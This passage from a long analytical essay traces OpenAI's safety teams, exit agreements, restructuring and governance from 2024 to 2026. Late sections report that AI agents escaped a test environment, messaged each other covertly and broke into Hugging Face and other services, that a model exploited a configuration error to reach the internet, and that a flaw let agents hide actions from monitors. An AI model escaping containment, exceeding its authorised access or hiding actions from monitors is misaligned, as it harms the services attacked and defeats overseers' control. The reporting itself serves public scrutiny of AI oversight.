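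Several safety researchers had left before them. William Saunders, of Superalignment, resigned in February and declined to say why. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance since 2022, quit in April and told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". That month OpenAI also dismissed two Superalignment members, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, allegedly for leaking information. DailyAI's *OpenAI’s superalignment meltdown* reports speculation by insiders that they were really dismissed for being allies of Sutskever, but neither explanation came with public evidence.

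### What Sutskever and Leike said

Sutskever said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally, which turned out to be a new company called Safe Superintelligence. He did not cite any complaint as a reason. In a statement reported by Hetzner (2024), he praised Altman, Brockman and Murati and said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial".

This endorsement is strange because he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying six months earlier. He may have changed his mind, or wanted to leave politely. But he held vested shares worth billions of dollars, and OpenAI was then asking departing employees to sign an agreement that put such shares at risk if they criticised the company. Unless he had negotiated better terms, his praise is weak evidence.

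Leike at first gave no reason for leaving, but on Friday 17 May he explained his decision in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time, and that they had reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Over the past years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

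Leike had been an executive and the head of alignment, so he knew first-hand what his team had asked for and what it got. He joined Anthropic later that month, so a sceptic could question his motives. But his complaint was specific enough for OpenAI to refute with figures if it was wrong. Altman didn't try to, and agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that their work would become part of OpenAI's broader research. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over as head of alignment science, the title given in DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024). Some of the researchers who stayed could continue similar projects in their new teams.

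OpenAI continued alignment research but dissolved a group that had its own leaders, its own claim on computing power and a public deadline of mid-2027. The group had lasted a little over ten months of its planned four years.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

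### What happened to the 20%

Kahn's half-dozen sources told him that OpenAI set each team's computing budget every quarter, and that between budgets a team could request "flex" computing, or extra processors for a new project. Superalignment's budget never came close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its flex requests went to Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, who usually refused them. Murati and others were also involved in those decisions. Murati, McGrew and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions.

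Whether this broke the promise depends on exactly what OpenAI had promised, which one source said the team never found out. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI had 100,000 processors in July 2023 (an invented figure), the team would get 20,000 for all four years under the first reading and 5,000 under the second. Under the third, it might get 1,000 until mid-2026 and then 17,000 for the last year.

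The sources' account rules out the first reading but leaves the second open, because "nowhere near 20%" could still be 5%. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, gives a figure of 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power. That would breach even the 5% version if both percentages were of the same total, but they may not be. If OpenAI's capacity had tripled since July 2023, 2% of the new total would be 6% of the old one.

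On the third reading, OpenAI could not have broken its promise by May 2024, because more than three years remained. But a company that planned to give Superalignment most of its promised computing power in the fourth year is unlikely to have dissolved the team in the first. The refused flex requests look bad on any reading. Refusals must have been common, since every team at OpenAI was short of processors after ChatGPT, but Superalignment was the only team to which the company had made a public promise.

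The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, and one said it had been there from the start. If the five are right, the team may have suffered because Sutskever, its leader, had voted to remove Altman. If the sixth is right, OpenAI was neglecting the promise while Sutskever was still on the board and in favour. The sources also said he was the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments about its share, which made the four-year commitment fragile.

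On 21 May, the day Fortune published Kahn's article, OpenAI (2024) posted an update on its safety practices, saying that its work on the safety of present and future models "has always happened across OpenAI". This is a fair point about closing one team, but it does not show how much computing power the other teams got for safety work.

### Schulman, Brundage and Campbell

Schulman succeeded Leike and ran alignment science for less than three months. He left for Anthropic in August, saying he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He also said he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment. That contradicts Leike fairly directly, though both may be right about their own months in the job, or Schulman may have been sparing his old colleagues' feelings. It is still odd that he thought he could focus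 on alignment better at a competitor when he already led that work at OpenAI.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, announced in October that he was leaving after more than six years. His team studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared to manage much more capable AI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said he was leaving mostly to be more independent. He wanted to publish on more subjects than OpenAI's review process comfortably allowed, and he thought people were right to distrust policy ideas from someone with a financial interest. He also felt he had already told the executives and the board what the gaps in readiness were.

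Newspapers picked up Brundage's view that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He immediately added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that being unready now is different from being off course. He also recommended working at OpenAI and called some limits on publishing reasonable, having helped to write them. He seems from his own account to have left mainly because he had reached the limit of what he could do from inside, though he is often listed among people who quit in protest.

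OpenAI then broke up the AGI Readiness team. The team's economists went to work for Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the others joined various teams. Brundage handed some projects to a new Mission Alignment team under researcher Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI later broke up that team too and moved its seven members elsewhere.

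Rosie Campbell, who worked for Brundage, left at the end of the year. In her farewell message she said she was glad that OpenAI had supported some neglected and slightly odd policy research, but that she could not see a place to continue it after her team ended. She told the court the same thing in 2026. Piedmont Exedra reported that OpenAI had offered the team's members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but that she found none that would let her do the work she wanted. (The article dates the end of Superalignment to late 2024, about half a year too late.) According to Business Insider, about half of her team left OpenAI instead of taking another job there.

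As far as is known, OpenAI dismissed nobody from the AGI Readiness team when it dissolved the team. Half of the members left anyway, because staying at OpenAI meant working on a different subject.

### Kokotajlo's estimate

The best-known figure for these departures comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI* that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at the company and that about 16 were left by August 2024. That is a loss of about 47%, the "nearly half" of the headline. He said the departures had "not been like a coordinated thing" and thought people were giving up one by one.

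Goldman names eight of the people who left: Schulman, Todor Markov, Jeffrey Wu, Steven Bills, Collin Burns, Yuri Burda, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jonathan Uesato. Adding Sutskever, Leike, Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and Kokotajlo brings the total to 14, although Kokotajlo may have used a different list. If he used this one, OpenAI fired two of the 14, so they had not given up. Schulman denied leaving over a lack of support.

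Kokotajlo had been gone for four months by then, though he still had friends doing this work at OpenAI. It's hard to tell who is included in his figure of 30. Superalignment alone had about 25 members in May, after several had already left, so he must have left out either some of them or most of the people on AGI Readiness and the Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks.

He left out those who work on the safety of current products. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) had reported in May that "many dozens" of employees still worked on AI safety. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left that month and sharply criticized companies that divide their internal critics, also noted that many colleagues still worked on policy and ethics.

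The estimate seems to count only the researchers who remained from an original group, not anyone who joined later. If OpenAI had recruited ten new AGI safety researchers over the summer, it would have had 26, not 16. OpenAI could have clarified this by providing its own count, but its spokesperson gave none and told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems."

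With these caveats, Kokotajlo's figure is a decent guide to how many of the people most worried about AGI were still at OpenAI by the end of the summer, but a poor one to the size of the company's safety effort.

### Hiring or departures?

Safety staff can shrink as a share of a company because they leave or because the company hires more people for other work. This example assumes that OpenAI had 30 AGI safety staff when it launched ChatGPT with about 300 employees. Nobody has published the real number for 2022, so the example uses Kokotajlo's figure for a later date. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023, and The New York Times put the total at more than 1,700 in 2024.

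| | AGI safety staff | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 30 (assumed) | 300 | 10% |
| November 2023, nobody has left | 30 | 770 | 3.9% |
| 2024, if nobody had left | 30 | 1,700 | 1.8% |
| 2024, after the departures | 16 | 1,700 | 0.9% |

Hiring alone cut the share of staff working on AGI safety by a factor of nearly six, and departures then cut it almost in half. Most of the fall therefore came from hiring. Keeping the share at 10% would have required 170 AGI safety staff.

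If OpenAI had only 15 such people in late 2022, the number would have doubled by early 2024 and then fallen back to about 15. Their share of the staff would still have dropped from 5% to 0.9%, but much of 2023 would look like a period of investment in safety.

The arithmetic also counts every employee equally, though those who left included the chief scientist and two successive heads of alignment. A new hire in sales slightly reduces the safety staff's share of the company, but the loss of a leader also removes the person who argued for their processors.

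### The exit agreements

On the day Leike posted his criticism, Vox reported one reason so few people had said such things before. OpenAI paid its staff largely in profit participation units, the stakes it had introduced in 2019. New employees signed paperwork saying that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, even those already vested.

A general release is normally just a promise not to sue. The one OpenAI gave departing employees also contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even on the basis of public information, and a ban on revealing that the promise existed. An employee could therefore earn units worth millions of dollars over several years and learn only when leaving that keeping them required agreeing to these terms.

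In a follow-up on 22 May, Vox reported on leaked documents that showed how OpenAI applied the rule. In two cases, departing employees had seven days to sign. When one asked for another week to review the papers, the company resisted. Another received an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity". When one man hired a lawyer and still refused to sign, the company dropped its threat to cancel his units but said he could not take part in future tender offers. Because OpenAI is a private company and tender offers were the main way to sell units, being excluded from them was nearly as serious as losing the units.

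Altman apologised on 18 May. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed, adding, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, then the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox had incorporation papers for the company that held the equity, which Altman had signed in April 2023, and they gave OpenAI wide power to cancel the equity or block its sale. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day rule in plain language.

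Altman may have signed without reading every clause, but his signature makes the apology harder to accept as a full account. Fortune (2025) reported that Markov, a former colleague who was by then working at Anthropic, stated in a court declaration that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how far he was involved. Whatever Altman knew, OpenAI's staff were actively using the threat that spring.

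OpenAI withdrew the policy within a week of the first report. It said it would never take away vested equity, removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except where those agreements were mutual. The exception may matter because senior employees, who know the most, are the most likely to have negotiated mutual agreements. The post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that the agreements had silenced hundreds of people and noted that few had publicly confirmed their release.

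These agreements distort the record of the whole period since 2019. A researcher's silence after leaving OpenAI in 2021 or 2022 used to look like mild evidence that she had no complaints. Silence and friendly farewells are now evidence of very little. The agreements also explain why Kahn's sources would not give their names, since some told him they feared for their vested equity.

The agreements also affected who became well known. Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he stood to lose units that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He could speak freely when others could not, so much of what the public knows about safety staff in 2024 comes from him. His willingness to risk the money is a good reason to think he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was a typical employee.

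### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have strong financial reasons not to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they protect people who report crimes, and most of what worried the signatories was legal.

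They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no financial retaliation for it.

2. An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

3. A culture in which staff can voice such concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.

4. No retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

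OpenAI had conceded much of the first principle two weeks earlier. The fourth would require much more. Under it, an employee who thought a model was dangerous could publish internal test results if the proper channels had failed, and until such a channel existed she could go straight to the public. A company has reason to resist this, since employees differ about what counts as a serious risk and a mistaken leak can't be undone. The signatories answered that a company can avoid such leaks by building a channel that people trust.

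All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, even though the company had just promised not to take away anyone's vested equity. They may have feared for their jobs or reputations instead.

OpenAI responded by pointing to an anonymous integrity hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee, The Decoder reported. A hotline run by the company does not meet the second principle, which requires a way to raise concerns with outsiders. Altman sat on the committee, so a complaint about him could have reached him.

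### OpenAI's answer

Altman and Brockman set out the company's case the day after Leike's posts. They said that nobody has a proven method for reaching AGI, and that OpenAI should learn about safety by closely testing the models it was building. OpenAI would need "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". They accepted that meeting the company's safety standard might delay some releases.

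One can agree with this and still think that Superalignment was the wrong way to organise the work. Safety researchers who sit beside the people building a model can fix problems while they are still easy to fix, whereas a separate team may write papers that nobody uses. RLHF became useful because alignment researchers worked on a real product. But when every team shares responsibility for safety, that work tends to lose out to each team's launch deadlines. This matters most for the problem Superalignment had been given, an AI too capable for people to check, because no current product depends on solving it.

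The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted in December 2023, was meant to deal with the launch problem by barring the release of any model that scored above "medium". The Preparedness team used it to score models on four dangers: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous action, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

GPT-4o was an early test of the new system. Three people told a reporter that members of the safety team had felt pressed to hurry through the tests to meet a May launch date chosen by the leadership. According to the report in the Sun Journal, the company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI denied cutting corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful, and later published a score of "medium" for GPT-4o. The model was therefore probably within the limit. But a rule like this is only useful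 if the testers are free to find a bad result, and it's hard to believe that one would have been welcome with the party already arranged.

The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May, eleven days after Leike's posts, was a larger change. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. It had 90 days to review the company's safety practices and could only make recommendations. A committee on which the chief executive helps to oversee his own decisions is a weak check, and OpenAI seems to have come to agree. In September it made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined the board in August (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Altman left the committee, and it gained the power to delay launches, according to *Sam Altman is off of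 OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024). OpenAI (2025) later described this as the authority to hold back a release "until safety concerns are resolved".

On paper this comes close to the veto Dario Amodei wanted in 2020, although the directors hold it rather than the safety team. It is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour from the year, but it came after most of the damage. The directors also work part-time and rely on staff to tell them when something is wrong. The committee began with five technical and policy experts from the company. The newsletter Obsolete found that by April 2025 only two of them, Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki, were still in similar jobs. Schulman had gone to Anthropic. Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, had left in November 2024, and OpenAI had moved Aleksander Mądry from leading Preparedness to working on AI reasoning.

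Altman gave a more personal explanation in an interview published in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* and Tech Brew quote him, in slightly different words, as saying that his outlook doesn't fit a lot of traditional AI safety work. He said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

The remark is compatible with everything he and Brockman wrote in 2024, since a person can think traditional AI safety is too theoretical and still care whether his models are dangerous. But it supports Leike's claim that the two sides disagreed about priorities, and it makes simple mismanagement a less likely explanation for the team's shortage of processors. It would also have been useful to the researchers OpenAI was asking to leave other jobs and join Superalignment in July 2023.

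## 2025 and 2026: the end of the profit cap, the Musk trial and the training pauses

### The plan OpenAI gave up

While its safety teams were breaking up in 2024, OpenAI was also preparing to replace the capped-profit company. Late that year it raised $6.6 billion. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company whose investors could own shares without a cap on their profits.

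In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation and making the nonprofit an entirely separate charity. According to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the change, the charity's planned work had no explicit connection to AI safety. The charity would have been well funded but would have had no control over the company.

Twelve former employees objected to the December plan in a brief they filed in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same. This didn't answer the objection about control, because under the plan the nonprofit would have kept its mission but no longer governed the company building AGI. The former employees were a better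 source on what OpenAI had told recruits than on what the law required.

OpenAI responded more bluntly to a petition that asked California's attorney general to oppose the change. In a letter of 15 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". But it had conceded the most important point earlier that month, when it announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

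The attorneys general of Delaware and California probably had more to do with this than the petition did. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. Her department says OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. That account favors her, but OpenAI's chairman largely confirmed it in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), writing that OpenAI had made several changes as a result of the discussions.

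### What replaced the cap

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. They all own ordinary stock, with no limit on their returns.

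Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also kept its access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 but gave up its last special rights as OpenAI's cloud provider. The companies had already loosened their exclusive 2019 arrangement in January 2025, and OpenAI had since been buying computing power from other suppliers too.

Under the old rules, the nonprofit would receive only the profit above investors' and employees' caps. It now gets about a quarter of all profit from the start. The following example assumes that the capped claims totaled $1 trillion (an invented figure) and that OpenAI had to pay them first.

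| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same amount when total profit is about 1.35 times the capped claims, because 26% of the profit then equals what is left after the claims. The nonprofit does better with shares if profit is lower than that and worse if it is higher, eventually by trillions of dollars.

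Whether this was a good bargain depends on how successful one expects OpenAI to be. If the company was right in 2019 to forecast profits far beyond the cap, the nonprofit has given up most of the money it could have expected. A sceptic about AGI would say that those profits were never going to come, so the nonprofit did well to exchange its claim on them for a fortune.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This partly protects the Foundation if OpenAI does extremely well. OpenAI says the extra stake would be "significant" but gives no percentage.

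Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. That September, the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). If both figures are right, the Foundation's share had fallen to about 23%, presumably because OpenAI had issued new stock.

The end of the cap probably did little to change the temptations facing an ordinary employee, since returns were always unlikely to reach the limit of 100 times the investment. It had more effect on the Foundation, the charity that is supposed to restrain the company, which now gets richer whenever the share price rises. At the October 2025 valuation, a delay that took a tenth off the company's value would have cost the Foundation about $13 billion. OpenAI presents this arrangement as an advantage that aligns everyone's incentives around "impact and growth".

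### What the attorneys general obtained

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on a long list of conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets them out in full, and Delaware's are very similar. Five matter most for safety:

1. The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. It has this power through a special class of stock, called Class N.

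2. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh the financial interests of shareholders.

3. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

4. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company. Within a year, a second director must also serve only on the Foundation's board.

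5. The company must publish a report every year on its progress towards the mission. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.

California can take a dispute over these terms to court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Charter never had that kind of legal force. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that Page Hedley, a former employee who had helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, called the second and third conditions "silver linings".

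Even so, the second condition is narrower than what it replaced. In 2019 OpenAI said that its company's first duty in all decisions was to the aims of the Charter. Directors may now consider shareholders' financial interests in every decision except those about safety and security, and OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions those are. The choice of a launch date could be classed either way, as it could under the 2019 conflict-of-interest rule.

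Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The old board did dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but this hardly refutes Weissman, since the chief executive was reinstated within days.

Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 is better evidence against Weissman. Kolter said that his committee had formally requested delays to two model releases, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. He was describing his own committee's work, and the public does not know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted. Still, these are rare examples of safety oversight delaying a launch without pressure from a scandal.

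The Foundation's independence is less convincing. When the restructuring closed, seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board, so replacing that board over a safety failure would mean dismissing themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. By September it had not named the second director who would serve the Foundation alone. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anybody to help oversee the company. The group had campaigned against the restructuring, so it was looking for faults, but it marked OpenAI as compliant on several conditions.

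The agreement also lets the Foundation's board give up the Class N stock, and the Foundation would lose its powers if it did. This would require advance notice to California, so Bonta would at least have time to go to court.

### The word "safely"

A month after the restructuring, OpenAI released its tax return for 2024. The mission statement in the return no longer mentioned safety. Gioino compared it with the statements in earlier returns.

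| Tax year | On safety | On money |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Help the world build safe AI | No need for a financial return |
| 2021 | Develop safe AI and deploy it responsibly | No need for a financial return |
| 2022 and 2023 | Build AI that safely benefits humanity | No need for a financial return |
| 2024 | No mention | No mention |

The statement for 2024 is a single sentence that defines the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino writes that every earlier return included the word "safely", but in the texts she reproduces, the word appears only from 2022. The earlier versions refer to "safe" AI.

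Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, took it as a sign that OpenAI was putting profit above the safety of its products. He warned that the two boards would be hard to hold accountable for safety if their mission did not mention it. Gioino quotes OpenAI as saying it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal".

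OpenAI has a reasonable case here. The new sentence nearly matches the mission in its 2018 Charter, so it wasn't invented for the investors of 2025. Ebrahim's worry about accountability seems overstated, because the agreements with the attorneys general mention safety repeatedly and bind OpenAI far more tightly than a description on a tax form.

The other deletion is more informative about the company. OpenAI had told the tax authorities for years that a need for financial return did not constrain it. Removing that claim made its tax filing more accurate. By late 2024 the claim was plainly untrue, because OpenAI had accepted billions of dollars that would become debt unless it gave investors better terms.

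### What the jury decided

Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, because the jury found that he had sued too late. He had asked for damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and for Altman's removal from the board. After a three-week trial, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours on 18 May 2026 and returned an advisory verdict. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

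The court found that Musk had brought his claims after the legal deadline, so it did not have to decide whether they were true. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether its founders had ever promised to remain a nonprofit.

The finding lends a little support to OpenAI's argument that Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit company and objected only when he could not control it. A jury that thought he had learned of the change recently would have been less likely to find that he sued too late. But Musk's knowing about the plans for years would not make them right, so OpenAI's supporters go too far if they treat the verdict as an acquittal.

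The verdict also removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public, and three weeks later OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock-market listing. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) put its revenue at $2 billion a month and its users at more than 900 million a week. OpenAI was still far from making a profit and needed investors to stay confident for years. The newspaper cited reports that the company would use up more than $100 billion by 2029.

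OpenAI's employees also had a financial interest in the share price. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reported that OpenAI was planning a tender offer at the $852 billion valuation. That was about ten times the valuation in the share sale pending when the board dismissed Altman.

### The safety teams in 2026

OpenAI now had thousands of employees. No reliable count of its AGI safety staff is public, but changes to particular teams are easier to follow. After OpenAI broke up the Mission Alignment team, the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, a title with no obvious power over launches.

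The Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, may also have been disbanded. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's statement that it had not disbanded the team. The dispute may be partly about what counts as disbanding, since a company can move most of a team's work elsewhere and keep the team's name.

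Outside experts had already accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without the protections against misalignment that its own Preparedness Framework required for a model with "high" cyber capability. OpenAI answered that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and said this one had not shown that ability. The July incident made that distinction harder to rely on, because the models involved reportedly acted alone for days, as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) noted.

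In that incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's staff had missed several chances to prevent it. According to Not For Private Gain, one team noticed in May that agents that were supposed to be separate were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

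OpenAI seems to have been in a hurry, though hindsight makes the warnings seem clearer than they were. Some staff may simply have misjudged something nobody had seen before, but that excuse is weaker if an employee was right to say that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI's monitors of the models' reasoning also did not run on these tests, which is hard to excuse because the company had publicly stressed how important it was to monitor models used internally.

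### The August and September pauses

After the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and restarted them one by one as it secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research".

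Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the halt, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported, and customers could still use OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* said the halt was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". The largest run restarted on 28 August.

On 20 September a research model still in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, in a second and broader pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) carried a Reuters report that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had set teams of agents to look for ways out and had fixed the flaws they found.

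OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Other launches continued, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a new product, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November.

With GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI held back a finished model while research on later ones continued. The 2026 training pauses instead slowed the development of the next model, something people worried about a race had always wanted and OpenAI had never publicly done. The pauses were short, about 25 days in total compared with more than six months of safety work on GPT-4, although the largest run was on hold for more than two weeks.

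Some of the cost will continue. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use when they run. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 20% that OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team, but the monitoring is a large safety expense that also slows research.

### Why did OpenAI stop?

The obvious explanation for the pauses is that OpenAI had been caught. Both followed a breach, and the first began only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. A company preparing to sell shares cannot risk another breach, so a chief executive who cared only about the share price might well have ordered the same two-week pause.

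Legal pressure probably also mattered. California law allows penalties against OpenAI for breaking its published safety framework, and Bonta had kept the right to enforce the 2025 agreement. He sued in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he alleged about 80 loss-of-control incidents and a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". These claims are still allegations. The lawsuit came too late to have caused the pauses, but OpenAI must have known beforehand that something like it was possible.

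OpenAI reacted more cautiously in September than in June, which is the best sign that something inside the company had changed. In June, staff saw suspicious behaviour and judged that the test could go on. In September, a model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI halted work on all its most capable models for 11 days. The company may have feared another scandal, or its leaders may really have begun to follow different people's advice.

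OpenAI also changed what happens when its new monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The monitors alert the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In this narrow case, the people who want to continue have to produce the evidence, the reverse of what Miles Brundage had feared. OpenAI later built a system, Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of an OpenAI post.

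None of this shows that safety staff have regained the influence they had in 2020. OpenAI's August statement does not name the people who decided on the pause, and Not For Private Gain could not find out whether Kolter's committee played any part in the events before the attack. The leadership may have listened to its security engineers, who had an urgent and practical problem, without giving more weight to researchers who worry about superintelligence.

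OpenAI was also late in updating its written rules. It had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the "critical" level, because the framework did not yet set out safeguards for such a model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had announced stronger safeguards by then but had not updated the framework. Deciding on safeguards after building the model is risky even if the safeguards turn out to be good, because the people choosing them already have a product they want to sell.

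Outsiders can now check a little more of OpenAI's work than before. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported finding several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. In November, OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other groups much deeper access to its models and staff, which it said also supported its commitments under an accord that AI companies had signed with the White House.

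On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, OpenAI published an essay in which Altman and Brockman said the September pause had "a real competitive cost". The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that they called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, so that careful laboratories would not fall behind. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.
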